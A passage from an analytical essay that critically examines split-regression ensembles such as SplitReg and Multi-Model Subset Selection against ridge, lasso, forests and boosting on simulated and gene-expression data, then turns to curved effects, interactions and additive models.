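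Splitting predictors at random doesn't beat ridge regression either. Mentch and Zhou matched averages of least-squares fits on random predictors to ridge, and found that the shrinkage is the same on average when each fit also uses a random subset of the observations. In *The Implicit Regularization of Ordinary Least Squares Ensembles*, LeJeune, Javadi and Baraniuk (2019) proved more generally that, for normally distributed data, a large ensemble of such fits has the same error as ridge as the data set grows, provided the number of predictors per fit is tuned. Ridge is the best linear method in that setting. Any gain over ridge from splitting therefore has to come from choosing which predictors to separate.

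Suppose SplitReg fits two equations with λ = 0 to two standardized predictors that have correlation ρ and are equally associated with the outcome. It puts the predictors in separate equations only if the diversity penalty κ is at least 1 − ρ. This threshold is 1 for uncorrelated predictors but only 0.1 at a correlation of 0.9, so a modest penalty separates highly correlated predictors and leaves uncorrelated ones in both equations.

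When the two predictors are in different equations, each gets the weight it would have if it were the only predictor. Averaging the two equations then gives weights whose sum is (1 + ρ)/2 times the sum from least squares on both predictors, and whose difference is (1 − ρ)/2 times the least-squares difference. At ρ = 0.9, the average keeps 95% of the sum and 5% of the difference.

This is sensible for near-copies, because 30 observations give a good estimate of the combined effect of two genes that move together but a poor estimate of how that effect divides between them. Ridge also shrinks the difference between the two effects more than their sum, but the contrast is weaker. With 30 observations, a ridge penalty of λ = 3 keeps the same 95% of the sum and still keeps 50% of the difference.

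Two highly correlated genes may really have opposite effects, with one raising the outcome and the other lowering it. One-predictor equations then miss most of the effect, and uniLasso has the same weakness. Multi-Model Subset Selection can avoid this if it allows at least two predictors per equation (t ≥ 2), because two genes that fit much better together than apart can end up in the same equation.

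### A bound on covariance

The method's developers derived a limit on the covariance between the ensemble's members. Standardize the predictors, and let

- r be the largest absolute correlation between any two predictors in the sample,
- K be a cap on the sum of absolute weights in each equation,
- ω be a cap on the overlap between any two equations, measured as in SplitReg.

The covariance between two equations' predictions is then at most

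ω(1 − r) + rK².

This bound follows from writing the covariance as a sum over pairs of weights, one from each equation. Pairs for the same gene count in full and total at most ω. Pairs for different genes are multiplied by the genes' correlation, which is at most r. All the pairs together total at most K². Counting every pair at the rate r gives at most rK², and counting the same-gene pairs in full adds at most ω(1 − r).

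Putting this into the formula for the variance of an average gives

variance of the average ≤ (1/G) × (average variance) + ((G − 1)/G) × [ω(1 − r) + rK²].

Lowering ω lowers the limit, which is the formal argument for penalizing overlap. But the limit is weakest when r is high, which is where the method can help most. With K = 1, forbidding all overlap lowers the limit on the covariance from 1 to 0.2 if r = 0.2, but only to 0.9 if r = 0.9.

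The "variance" in this bound measures how widely the predictions spread from rat to rat within one training sample, whereas the variance that enters prediction error measures how much the prediction for a given rat changes from one training sample to another. Predicting the mean for every rat gives a spread of zero but may still be a poor method. The bound shows that limiting overlap pulls the ensemble's predictions toward the mean, but a separate argument is needed to show that this lowers the error.

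### Hedging between two near-identical genes

The developers' argument for lower error starts with a gene that looks useful by chance. Suppose gene A has an effect of 1 on the outcome, the noise variance is 1, and gene B has no effect on it and is independent of A. In the training sample, however, A and B happen to be almost perfectly correlated.

A method that has to pick one of the two genes picks the right one, A, about half the time. If it picks A, the relative prediction error is 1. If it picks B, it gives B a weight of about 1, and on new data, where the two genes are independent again, its prediction is unrelated to the outcome. The error is then 3, the sum of the noise (1), the missed effect of A (1) and the false effect of B (1). The expected error is 2, no better than always predicting the mean.

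Averaging two one-gene equations, one for A and one for B, gives ½A + ½B. This differs from the true signal by ½A − ½B, which has a variance of ¼ + ¼ = ½. The expected error is 1.5, so averaging halves the excess error.

Ridge regression gets the same 1.5 with one equation. According to *Genomic selection using regularized linear regression models*, ridge gives each of k identical predictors 1/k of the weight that one of them would get alone. With a small penalty, A and B each get a weight of about ½, which gives the same equation as the split ensemble. If A and B are equally likely to be the real predictor and nothing in the sample distinguishes them, no method can do better on average. The example is a good argument against picking one gene, but it supports ridge or the elastic net as much as it supports splitting.

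It is also an extreme case. With 30 observations, an effect of 1 and a noise variance of 1, the chance of preferring B is

Φ(−√(30(1 − r)/2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. This comes to 35% at a sample correlation of 0.99, 11% at 0.9 and about 1% at 0.65. Among 200 independent genes and 30 rats, the strongest accidental correlation between any two genes would typically be about 0.65. (There are many potential impostors, so the total risk is larger than for one pair.)

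Correlations near 1 in gene data are nearly always real, and when they are, picking the wrong gene adds little prediction error. Ignoring the error in estimating the weights, picking the wrong gene a fifth of the time in the earlier example with a true correlation of 0.95 gives an expected error of about 1.02. Averaging the two one-gene equations also gives about 1.02.

### Every split of eight predictors

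In 2026 the developers tested the idea on a problem small enough for an exact search, with 30 observations and eight predictors, six of which affected the outcome. They computed the expected prediction error for all 255 nonempty subsets of the predictors and all 3,025 pairs of equations with no predictors in common.

They deliberately gave the training data different correlations from the test data. They transformed the simulated training sample so that its correlations exactly matched a chosen target, while the test data kept the population's correlations. The results below are for the best subset and the best split with a target of 0.9, and every figure is divided by the noise variance.

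| | Squared bias | Variance of one equation | Covariance between equations | Variance of the prediction | Relative prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best subset | 0.206 | – | – | 0.729 | 1.936 |
| Best split into two equations | 0.056 | 0.321 | 0.047 | 0.184 | 1.257 |

The variance of 0.184 agrees with the formula for an average, since ½ × 0.321 + ½ × 0.047 = 0.184. The published parts of the split's error add up to 1 + 0.056 + 0.184 = 1.240, slightly less than the 1.257 in the table. This discrepancy is small next to the gap of about 0.68 between the two methods.

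Nearly four fifths of the improvement came from lower variance, and the rest came from lower bias. The best subset kept predictors 1, 3, 5 and 6. It dropped 2 and 4, although both had real effects, because a least-squares equation with all six highly correlated predictors would have had very unstable weights. The best split put predictors 3 and 6 in one equation and 1, 4 and 5 in the other. This reduced the bias by including predictor 4, whose effect was twice that of predictor 2. Averaging the two equations gives one equation with five weights, one more than the best subset has.

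These are the best results each approach could have achieved, chosen using the expected errors. Someone with only the 30 observations would have to guess which of the 3,025 splits to use, and would sometimes guess badly.

The altered correlations also account for much of the gap. The two-predictor case can be worked out by hand. Suppose the training sample has 30 observations, the two predictors have a sample correlation of exactly 0.9, and the noise variance is 1. The table gives the relative prediction error on new data where the correlation is still 0.9 and on new data where it is zero.

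| Method | Effects 1 and 1, correlation stays | Effects 1 and 1, correlation vanishes | Effects 1 and 0, correlation stays | Effects 1 and 0, correlation vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on both | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.07 | 1.35 |
| Two one-predictor equations, averaged | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.47 |
| Ridge on both, λ = 3 | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.23 |

When the correlation stays, all three methods are within 0.04 of each other. When it vanishes, the excess error of least squares is five times as large, because its mistake in dividing the effect between the two predictors now matters. Splitting then does much better than the other two methods if the two effects are equal, but worse than both if only one predictor matters. Ridge is never the worst of the three.

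The comparison published in 2026 for the eight predictors tests the split against best subset selection, which doesn't shrink its weights. The example code in *splitSelect*, an R package on CRAN for exhaustive split searches, sets up a stricter test. It runs ridge, the lasso and the elastic net on the same data as the split. Neighboring predictors have a correlation of 0.9 in the training sample and 0.1 in the new data, and all six true effects are positive.

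## How accurate and how readable the split models proved

Christidis and colleagues found that more than 68% of the 3,025 splits of the eight predictors had a lower error than the best subset, so a split chosen at random would usually have done better. In practice, cross-validation has to choose how to divide hundreds of predictors using only a few dozen observations. The developers tested how well that works in simulations and on several gene-expression datasets.

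### 500 predictors and 50 observations

The 2026 simulation has 500 predictors in 20 independent blocks of 25, and neighboring predictors within a block have a correlation of 0.9. Only the 100 predictors in four of the blocks affect the outcome, with effects that vary in size and alternate in sign. The signal-to-noise ratio is 1, so always predicting the mean gives an error of 2 relative to the noise variance. The team fit each method to 50 observations, tested it on 5,000 new ones, and averaged the results over 50 data sets.

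Two of the rivals are XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient boosting, and Random GLM, an ensemble of linear equations that Song and colleagues published in 2013. For each equation, Random GLM draws a random sample of the observations and a random set of the predictors, keeps the predictors most correlated with the outcome, and runs forward selection on those. It then averages the equations (100 by default).

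The last two columns of the table come from two measures that the team reported. Recall is the share of the 100 active predictors that a method used, and precision is the share of its chosen predictors that were active. The elastic net had a recall of 9.6% and a precision of 55.9%, so it used about 9.6 / 0.559 ≈ 17 predictors. (These counts are approximate because both measures are averages over 50 data sets.)

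| Method | Relative prediction error | Signal variance recovered | Predictors used | Share of those that were active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitReg, 5 equations | 1.613 | 39% | 193 | 35% |
| Random GLM, 100 equations | 1.620 | 38% | 493 | 20% |
| Multi-Model Subset Selection, 5 equations | 1.658 | 34% | 73 | 59% |
| Elastic net | 1.735 | 27% | 17 | 56% |
| Best subset selection (approximate) | 1.741 | 26% | 29 | 60% |
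| Random forest, 500 trees | 1.748 | 25% | 500 | 20% |
| Lasso | 1.785 | 22% | 14 | 56% |
| Always predicting the mean | 2 | 0% | 0 | – |
| Random forest, 5 trees | 2.148 | None | 69 | 24% |
| XGBoost | 2.219 | None | 188 | 23% |
| Random GLM, 5 equations | 2.775 | None | 128 | 28% |

SplitReg and random GLM effectively tied. Their errors differ by 0.007, and the published table has no standard errors. SplitReg used only five equations, whereas random GLM with five equations did far worse than predicting the mean. The forest did about as well as the single sparse equations, slightly worse than the elastic net and best subset selection and slightly better than the lasso. Every method missed most of the signal, which is unsurprising with only 50 observations to identify 100 effects.

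Among the six linear methods other than random GLM with five equations, error tends to fall as the number of predictors rises. The lasso, with 14 predictors, had the highest error, and the methods with 193 and 493 predictors had the lowest. SplitReg's lead over the elastic net could therefore come from splitting the predictors or from using more of them.

About three quarters of SplitReg's lead over the elastic net was present before any averaging. One equation used alone had an error of 1.641, and averaging the five lowered it by only 0.028. For averaged predictions, this reduction equals the mean squared distance between an equation's predictions and the ensemble's, so the five equations made nearly the same predictions. Each used at least 39 predictors on average, more than twice as many as the elastic net. A single elastic net with a weaker penalty might have come close to SplitReg, although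 cross-validation did not choose one.

Multi-Model Subset Selection gained much more from averaging. Its individual equations had an average error of 2.194, worse than predicting the mean, while the ensemble had an error of 1.658. The final least-squares fit explains much of the gap. Each equation had about 15 predictors, and estimating 15 weights from 50 observations multiplies its unexplained variance by about 1 + 15/34 = 1.44, even if the predictors were chosen in advance. An equation whose 15 predictors could capture half of the signal would therefore have an error of about 1.5 × 1.44 ≈ 2.2.

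The 100 active predictors exactly fill four blocks of 25, so no block contains both real signals and noise variables, although the team describes the task as separating the two within a block. In this simulation, inactive predictors therefore carry no information about the outcome, and any predictor strongly correlated with an active one is also active. Gene data rarely have this structure, which is also present in the earlier study's simulation.

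### The 108 earlier settings

In 2022 Christidis and colleagues compared 11 methods on a much wider range of simulated problems, all with 50 observations. They varied the number of predictors (150 or 500), the share that were active (10%, 20% or 40%), the correlation between predictors (0.2, 0.5 or 0.8) and the SNR (1, 3 or 5). Every pair of predictors had the same correlation in half of the settings, while in the other half only the active predictors were correlated, and only with each other.

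Random GLM and the forest each ran at two sizes, which made 13 entries. The team ranked the entries by prediction error in each setting and averaged the ranks. Multi-Model Subset Selection had the best average rank, 2.3. SplitReg averaged 2.8 with an elastic net penalty and 3.5 with a lasso penalty. Random GLM with 100 equations averaged 5.1, best subset selection 5.2, the forest 5.8, the elastic net 6.1, the lasso 6.9 and XGBoost 11.3. Random GLM ranked much better with 500 predictors (3.6) than with 150 (6.5).

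The average ranks hide a difference between the two halves of the study. In the detailed results for 500 predictors, Multi-Model Subset Selection ranked about fourth on average when all predictors were correlated. Its average rank over both halves was 2.56, so it must have ranked first almost every time when only the active predictors were correlated. In that half, as in the 2026 simulation, any predictor that resembles a useful one is also useful. With real genes, however, a common problem is that a useless gene closely resembles a useful one.

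The next table covers settings in which every pair of the 500 predictors was correlated and 50 predictors were active. SplitReg uses the elastic net penalty, and random GLM and the forest use their default sizes.

| Correlation | SNR | Multi-Model Subset Selection | SplitReg | Random GLM | Forest | Best subset | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 1.21 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.36 |
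| 0.2 | 5 | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.75 | 2.76 | 1.92 | 2.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.30 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.51 | 1.27 | 1.44 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 1.23 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.16 |

The forest was the best method when the data were noisy and the correlation was 0.5 or 0.8, but by far the worst of the six at a correlation of 0.2 and an SNR of 5. SplitReg was never far from the best. Multi-Model Subset Selection did worse than best subset selection in four of the six rows. In this study, the software for best subset selection included a ridge-type penalty, so one equation with shrinkage often did slightly better than the average of five equations without shrinkage.

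Most of the accuracy gaps at high correlation are tiny because of how the effects were simulated. The active coefficients were all similar in size and about four in five were positive, so their effects on the predictors' shared movement mostly added up. At a correlation of 0.8, that shared movement carries about 99% of the signal in these settings. Any method that averages enough predictors can measure it, which leaves little room for a more sophisticated method to do better.

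The team also varied the number of equations, using 500 predictors and an SNR of 3. The active predictors were correlated only with each other, which is the favorable case for splitting. Always predicting the mean would score 4. The results below are for 50 active predictors.

| Method | Models | Error of the ensemble | Average error of one model | Average correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
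| Best subset selection | 1 | 1.39 | 1.39 | – |
| Multi-Model Subset Selection | 2 | 1.29 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Multi-Model Subset Selection | 3 | 1.21 | 1.65 | 0.82 |
| Multi-Model Subset Selection | 4 | 1.23 | 1.77 | 0.80 |
| Multi-Model Subset Selection | 5 | 1.19 | 1.80 | 0.79 |
| Random GLM | 5 | 2.47 | 7.50 | 0.23 |
| Random GLM | 100 | 1.36 | 7.70 | 0.23 |

As the number of equations rises, each one predicts less accurately, but the ensemble improves because the equations agree less. Random GLM shows the same pattern in a more extreme form. Its equations have nearly twice the error of predicting the mean, but their errors differ so much that averaging 100 of them gives a good prediction. Averaging only five does not, as with the noisy members in the variance example.

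In the figures Christidis and colleagues report, two split equations beat 100 random GLM equations only with 50 active predictors, although they write that this holds for any number of active predictors. With 100 active predictors, the two split equations scored 1.31 and random GLM 1.25 (lower is better), and with 200 they scored 1.28 and 1.17. In those two cases, two split equations were also no better than one best subset equation. Five split equations beat random GLM in all three cases, but by only 0.02 with 200 active predictors.

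Fitting more equations also takes longer. Cross-validation for Multi-Model Subset Selection took about five seconds of computing time with two equations and 56 seconds with five. SplitReg took 15 seconds with five.

### The rat data

The 2022 study also ran the methods on the rat data. The errors below are plain mean squared errors, averaged over the 50 random splits.

| Method | Error | Average error of one member |
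|---|---|---|
| Multi-Model Subset Selection, 5 equations | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Random GLM, 100 equations | 0.45 | 1.67 |
| Best subset selection | 0.59 | – |
| SplitReg (elastic net penalty), 5 equations | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Elastic net | 0.63 | – |
| Lasso | 0.65 | – |
| Random forest, 500 trees | 0.67 | 1.03 |
| Random GLM, 5 equations | 0.69 | 1.71 |
| XGBoost | 0.84 | 1.04 |

The gene data give the best evidence for splitting in the regression studies, because nobody designed the relationship between the genes. Together, five short equations predicted as accurately as 100 random ones and had about a quarter less error than best subset selection. Each of the five was also nearly as accurate as the best subset equation and more accurate than the lasso's, so each was a useful model by itself. The forest was no more accurate than the lasso.

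The study labels the spread next to each average as a standard error, but the numbers look like standard deviations across the 50 splits. If the lasso's spread of 0.25 were the standard error of an average over 50 splits, its error would have varied by about 1.8 from split to split, nearly three times its mean. If the spreads are standard deviations, the gap between 0.45 and 0.59 is far too large to be explained by which splits were drawn. However, all 50 splits reuse the same 120 rats, so the result is weaker evidence about a new group of rats. The spread for Multi-Model Subset Selection was 0.08, about a third of the lasso's, so its accuracy depended much less on which 30 rats it was trained on.

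SplitReg gained almost nothing on these data. Its members had nearly the same error as the ensemble, which means they made nearly the same predictions, and the result was close to an ordinary elastic net. The order was reversed in the 2026 simulation, where SplitReg beat Multi-Model Subset Selection. The accuracy of split ensembles therefore depends on the version and the data, and a researcher would have to compare the versions on the data at hand.

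### Which rivals are missing

Every simulated outcome in the two regression studies is a weighted sum of the predictors plus noise. Trees have to approximate a straight line with steps, so a forest's flexibility is only a disadvantage here. The simulations are a reasonable test of whether a few equations can match the accuracy an ensemble gains by averaging and by using weak predictors, but they cannot show whether a few linear equations predict as well as a forest when effects are curved or predictors interact.

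The competing methods were also tuned less than the split methods. In the 2022 study, every program ran with its default settings. Cross-validation chose the lasso's penalty and the number of XGBoost's trees, but the forest used the default number of candidate predictors per split, although Mentch and Zhou had found that the best number depends on the SNR. Multi-Model Subset Selection was tuned over 15 combinations of equation length and overlap. XGBoost's 2.219 in the 2026 simulation is a sign of poor tuning rather than a limit of boosting, because a booster that stopped before its first tree would have scored 2.

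The most important omission from both studies is ridge regression. The elastic net in the 2022 study used a fixed mixture of three parts lasso to one part ridge, so it could not become ridge when that would have helped. Ridge should do well on these problems because many predictors matter, they are strongly correlated, and in the 2022 settings one shared movement carries much of the signal. Random splitting is equivalent to ridge in simple cases, and the two linear methods that used the most predictors had the lowest errors in the 2026 study. Without a ridge result, it is hard to say whether SplitReg beat the elastic net by splitting well or by behaving more like ridge. Principal-component regression would have been another natural comparison for gene data.

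The relaxed lasso is missing too, although Hastie and colleagues had found it the most reliable way to fit a single short equation. Single equations may therefore be more accurate than this comparison suggests, at least at high signal-to-noise ratios. The accuracy gap between splitting and the best single equation is probably smaller than the gap between splitting and the lasso.

### How much there is to read

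Christidis and colleagues describe their ensembles as sparse and interpretable. In the 2026 simulation, that description fits Multi-Model Subset Selection loosely and SplitReg hardly at all. SplitReg used about 193 of the 500 predictors, and about 125 of those had no connection with the outcome. Written as one equation, it takes 386 arithmetic operations to compute by hand, compared with 146 for Multi-Model Subset Selection and 34 for the elastic net. SplitReg is easier to inspect than a forest because each of the 193 weights has a fixed meaning. But a geneticist using it to choose genes to study would get a long list, most of it unrelated to the outcome.

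The number of predictors also depends heavily on the problem. In the 2022 experiment on the number of equations, with 50 active predictors, the five-equation ensemble used about 49 predictors and best subset selection about 42. About 85% of the ensemble's predictors were active, compared with 54% for best subset selection, so splitting improved accuracy while adding only about seven predictors.

That result again comes from data in which only the active predictors were correlated. When every pair of predictors had a correlation of 0.5 and the SNR was 3, only 14% of the predictors in the five-equation ensemble were active, compared with 10% expected from a random draw. The lasso's share was also 14%, but it selected about 25 predictors and the ensemble selected about 68. Neither list would have helped much in finding the active predictors, even though both methods predicted fairly well.

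The ensemble for the rats was much shorter. Christidis and colleagues report that it used 28 genes, 27 of them in at least two equations and 20 in exactly three. Counting each appearance gives 20 × 3 + 7 × 2 + 1 = 75, the number that five equations of 15 genes would contain. Averaging the equations gives a single equation with 28 weights, and every shared gene had the same sign in each equation that used it. A geneticist could read a list of 28 genes, and the ensemble predicted better than the shorter equations did.

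By the same counts, any two of the five equations shared nearly seven of their 15 genes on average, so the equations are less distinct than they may seem. Christidis and colleagues suggest ranking genes by the number of equations that use them, reasoning that a gene without substitutes will turn up repeatedly. But none of the 28 genes appeared in more than three equations, which suggests that cross-validation had capped the overlap at three. In that case, 20 of the 28 tie for first place, and the ranking does little to separate the genes.

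A reader can always combine the equations into one without changing any prediction, so keeping them apart makes sense only if each is worth reading alone. In the rat data each one was, since a typical member predicted about as well as best subset selection. In the 2026 simulation, a typical member of Multi-Model Subset Selection predicted worse than the mean response. The developers criticize black-box ensembles because the members are unreliable alone, and by that standard their own ensemble failed in this simulation. About 60% of the predictors in its equations were active, the same as for best subset selection, so the equations did help identify which predictors mattered, but their weights made the predictions poor.

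Christidis and colleagues respond to the complaint that several equations are harder to interpret than one by arguing that, when predictors are strongly correlated, the data often cannot identify the true mechanism. A single sparse equation then gives false certainty, they argue, because it represents only one of several possible explanations. Their ensemble instead offers "alternative, mathematically valid explanatory pathways."

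This is a good argument against the lasso, whose equation does not show that another gene would have done equally well. The elastic net keeps near-copies together, but its single list does not show which genes are substitutes and which add something new. Two equations that each contain one of the near-copies do show this. On the rat data, only four of the 20 genes that appeared in three equations were in the best subset equation, so someone who read only that equation would have dismissed the other 16.

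The argument requires that the alternatives be valid, and five equations that predict worse than the mean are not valid explanations. It also assumes that readers can use several equations of 15 genes each, which the developers did not test on people. In the apartment-price experiments, eight coefficients in one equation were enough to make participants worse at guessing the model's output. A split ensemble may be more useful as a list of candidate genes, with groups that show which ones can replace each other, than as a set of equations to calculate with.

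### Yes-or-no outcomes

Christidis and colleagues tested the logistic version more widely, comparing ensembles of ten equations with 12 other methods, including the relaxed lasso, in simulations with 1,000 predictors and either 50 or 100 observations. The split ensemble with an elastic net penalty had the best average rank for accuracy, 2.1 out of 14 entries. The best rival, an average of 100 elastic nets fitted to random samples of the observations and predictors, had an average rank of 3.4. The elastic net averaged 6.3, the forest 7.1, the lasso 7.7 and the relaxed lasso 8.9.

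Some of the simulations added interactions or squared terms. The split ensemble kept its lead (1.7 with interactions and 1.8 with squared terms), while the forest fell to 8.4 and 8.5, the opposite of what people would expect from trees. But the added terms were few and weak, so a linear method would lose little by ignoring them. With 100 active predictors, there were ten interactions, and their coefficients were on average half the size of the linear ones.

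The scoring also contributed to the forest's low rank for accuracy. All methods predicted "yes" only above a probability of 50%, and "yes" was the rarer outcome in every simulation. The forest had the best average rank at recognizing "no" cases and one of the worst at recognizing "yes" cases, which suggests that its probabilities rarely reached 50%. With a lower cutoff, the forest would have caught more "yes" cases. On the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a method orders cases by risk and uses no cutoff, its average rank was 3.2 in the simulations without added terms, close behind the split ensembles.

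The methods performed more similarly on real data. The team took 58 lung tumors of two types, kept the 500 genes that differed most reliably between the types, and repeatedly fitted each method to half of the tumors.

| Method | Accuracy, lung tumors | Average accuracy of one member | Accuracy, thyroid samples | Average accuracy of one member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split ensemble (elastic net penalty), 10 equations | 93% | 92% | 90% | 86% |
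| Elastic net | 92% | – | 88% | – |
| Lasso | 91% | – | 86% | – |
| Random GLM, 100 equations | 91% | 82% | 90% | 76% |
| Random forest, 500 trees | 90% | 77% | 91% | 73% |
| XGBoost | 81% | 76% | 85% | 79% |

With 29 test tumors, the one-percentage-point lead over the elastic net amounts to about a third of a tumor. If the team used all 58 tumors, including the test tumors, to choose the 500 genes, every accuracy is a little too high. The thyroid data have a similar weakness. The 16 tumors and 35 normal samples come from the same patients, so a random division can put one patient's tissue in both the training and test sets. Neither flaw obviously favors one method.

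On the lung data, the equations in the split ensemble used an average of 24 genes each, compared with 38 for the ordinary elastic net, and each was as accurate as the elastic net. This is the strongest support for the claim that each equation can be used on its own. A doctor who had only one of the ten equations would have lost about one point of accuracy compared with using all ten.

The developers also credit the ensemble with finding genes that other methods miss. PTGFRN, a gene that earlier work had linked to the spread of lung cancer, appeared in the split ensemble in 94% of the random divisions and in the elastic net's equation in 38%. The comparison is uneven because ten equations of 24 genes can include up to 240 of the 500 candidates, which gives almost any gene a better chance of appearing than one list of 38 does. Christidis and colleagues make the same point about the ensemble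 of 100 random elastic nets, and it applies to their own method to a lesser degree.

In their analysis, adding equations improved accuracy slightly. In one simulated case with 50 observations and 1,000 predictors, accuracy was 86% with one equation and 87% with two, five or seven. When twice as many predictors were active, accuracy rose from 87% with one equation to 89% with two, and stayed there with five. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been right 80% of the time, so one equation gained six or seven percentage points over that baseline, and the extra equations added only one or two more.

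### Outliers, rare outcomes and outside tests

The developers have since adapted the method to messier data. *Robust Multi-Model Subset Selection* (2023) presents a version that resists outliers, unusual observations that can distort a least-squares fit. The researchers compared it with single-model methods on simulated data and on real data they had deliberately contaminated. The tests therefore support using a few equations instead of one, but don't show how a forest would do on the same data. According to Christidis and colleagues, another version handles tables with scattered wrong entries by dividing the predictors step by step instead of fitting all the equations together. They also describe a 2026 extension by Yang and colleagues for data in which one outcome is rare, which makes some kinds of mistake more serious than others.

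The people who developed the split methods also designed the simulations, chose the data sets and ran the rival methods in every comparison above, so these comparisons are not independent checks. The reference list of *Robust Multi-Model Subset Selection* gives the 2022 study as in press at the journal *Computational Statistics and Data Analysis*, which means that reviewers examined the study, not that they reran the comparisons. The logistic paper is presented as a proof of concept and leaves independent validation to later work by others. The developers have published their code and the data-generating scripts, so adding a ridge regression and a properly tuned forest to the 2026 simulation would be a small job.

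## When effects are curved or predictors interact

Trees can fit curves and interactions, but a split ensemble can't, because it averages to a single linear equation. A forest can therefore beat every linear method when the outcome has a curved relationship with a predictor or depends on two predictors in combination. Neither shrinkage nor splitting lets a linear method fit these effects.

### Signals that a weighted sum misses

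Suppose each gene is either high (+1) or low (−1), with equal probability and independently of the others, and the outcome is the product of two genes plus noise:

y = A × B + noise.

The outcome is 1 above its average when the two genes match and 1 below when they differ. Among rats with a high A, half have a high B and half a low one, so their average outcome is the same as for rats with a low A. The same is true of gene B, so even with unlimited data the best linear equation would give both genes a weight of zero, and the best sum of one curve per gene would also be flat.

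If the noise variance is 1, these models have a relative prediction error of 2, the same as always predicting the mean. An equation with the single term A × B has an error of 1.

The same thing happens with any two independent predictors whose averages are zero. Real readings often have averages well above zero, which makes the problem much milder. If both genes have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, we can write them as 3 + a and 3 + b. Their product is 9 + 3a + 3b + ab, with variance 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. The linear terms 3a and 3b account for 18 of the 19, so a linear equation can predict well even when the true effect is a product.

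Linear equations have the same problem with curved effects. If the outcome is x² and x is distributed symmetrically around zero, the best straight line is flat, while a single curve fits the outcome exactly.

Many interactions fall between these extremes. Suppose the outcome rises by 4 only when genes A and B are both high. The signal then has a variance of 3. The best weighted sum adds 2 for each high gene and is off by 1 for every rat, so it captures two thirds of the signal. With a noise variance of 1, the error is 4 for always predicting the mean, 2 for the weighted sum, and 1 for a model with one rule ("both high").

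In each example, a very small model of the right form is perfect.

### Searching for the right pair

Finding that model can be hard. With 500 predictors there are 124,750 pairs and about 20.7 million triples. The original rat data, with 18,975 genes, have about 180 million pairs. A computer can check all the pairs quickly, but the more candidates there are, the more likely a useless one is to look good by chance.

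If none of 500 independent predictors is related to the outcome, the strongest sample correlation in 50 observations is typically about 0.44. Among their 124,750 pairwise products, it is about 0.6. A single predictor with a true correlation of 0.5, which explains a quarter of the outcome's variance, would therefore have the strongest sample correlation more often than not, but a product with the same true correlation usually would not. In the A × B example, the true correlation is 0.71, so the right product would usually rank first.

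A forest doesn't solve this problem. When a tree splits on gene A, the two groups have the same expected outcome, so A looks no better than an irrelevant gene. The tree finds the right combination only if it happens to split on A and then on B. With 500 genes and 50 observations that is rare, and a forest would do little better than predicting the mean. The black box has no advantage here, although an accurate small model exists.

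The forest does much better in the "both high" example. Gene A has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, so a tree has a fair chance of splitting on it. Among the rats with a high A, gene B makes a difference of 4, which is easy to find. Forests have the clearest advantage over linear methods on interactions like this one, where each predictor also has some effect on its own.

A search for a small model can also limit itself to pairs in which one or both predictors have effects of their own. If ten of 500 predictors do, 45 pairs contain two of them and 4,945 contain at least one. Either limit would exclude a pure product like A × B, where neither predictor has an effect of its own. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) proposes getting candidate pairs from a tabular foundation model, a neural network pretrained on very many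 tables.

### Additive models

The usual way to add curves to a readable model is to give each predictor its own and add them up, with a few two-predictor terms if necessary:

prediction = mean + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + a few terms fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ).

This is an additive model. To get a prediction, a reader looks up the predictors' contributions on their separate plots and adds them. A pair term needs a two-way chart, usually a grid of colored squares.

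The explainable boosting machine is the best-known method for fitting one. It uses gradient boosting, but until the last step each tree can split on only one predictor:

1. Take one boosting step with the first predictor, then one with the second, and so on through the whole list.
2. Go through the list again, usually hundreds of times or more.
3. Rank the pairs of predictors by how much a simple two-way division of the data would reduce the remaining error, and fit terms for the top few in the same way.

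When each tree splits on only one gene, all the trees for a given gene add up to a single step-shaped curve, so thousands of trees can be shown as one plot per gene. In ordinary boosting, a tree can split on several genes, so the trees can't be simplified this way.

An additive model can still be too large to read. The explainable boosting machine fits each predictor in turn and so drops almost none, which means 200 genes produce 200 plots. When two genes are nearly identical, each picks up part of the shared effect, much as in ridge regression. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) sensibly measures this burden by counting the separate fitted pieces a reviewer would have to inspect. By that count, an additive model of 200 genes is far more complex than a ten-gene equation. A sparse additive model needs an extra penalty on the number of predictors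 whose curves aren't flat.

Curves also take more data to estimate than straight lines, because even a simple curve needs three or four coefficients per predictor instead of one. With 30 rats, least squares could fit only a handful of such curves, so the estimates have to be shrunk heavily.

### How much each kind of term is worth

Jerome Friedman's test function is a standard way to compare methods on curved and interacting effects:

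y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − ½)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise.

The predictors are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The function has one interaction, one U-shaped curve and two straight lines. The signal variance is about 23.8 and the noise variance is 1, so the noise is very small relative to the signal. The next table gives the lowest error each kind of model could reach with unlimited data.

| Form of model | Share of signal captured | Relative prediction error |
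|---|---|---|
| Always predicting the mean | 0% | 24.8 |
| Best linear equation | 75% | 6.9 |
| One curve for each of the five predictors | 93% | 2.8 |
| Five curves and one term for the pair x₁, x₂ | 100% | 1 |

Curves recover about 70% of what the linear equation misses. The pair term recovers only the remaining 30% because the curves for x₁ and x₂ already capture each variable's own effect.

In *Asymptotic Consistency and Generalization in Hybrid Algorithms*, Galvão and Moral (2025) simulated this function with 50 to 1,000 observations and 5 to 100 predictors, of which only the first five mattered. They generated ten data sets for each combination and compared the lasso, ridge regression and the elastic net with a random forest and four boosting programs. Their main results are for 50 predictors.

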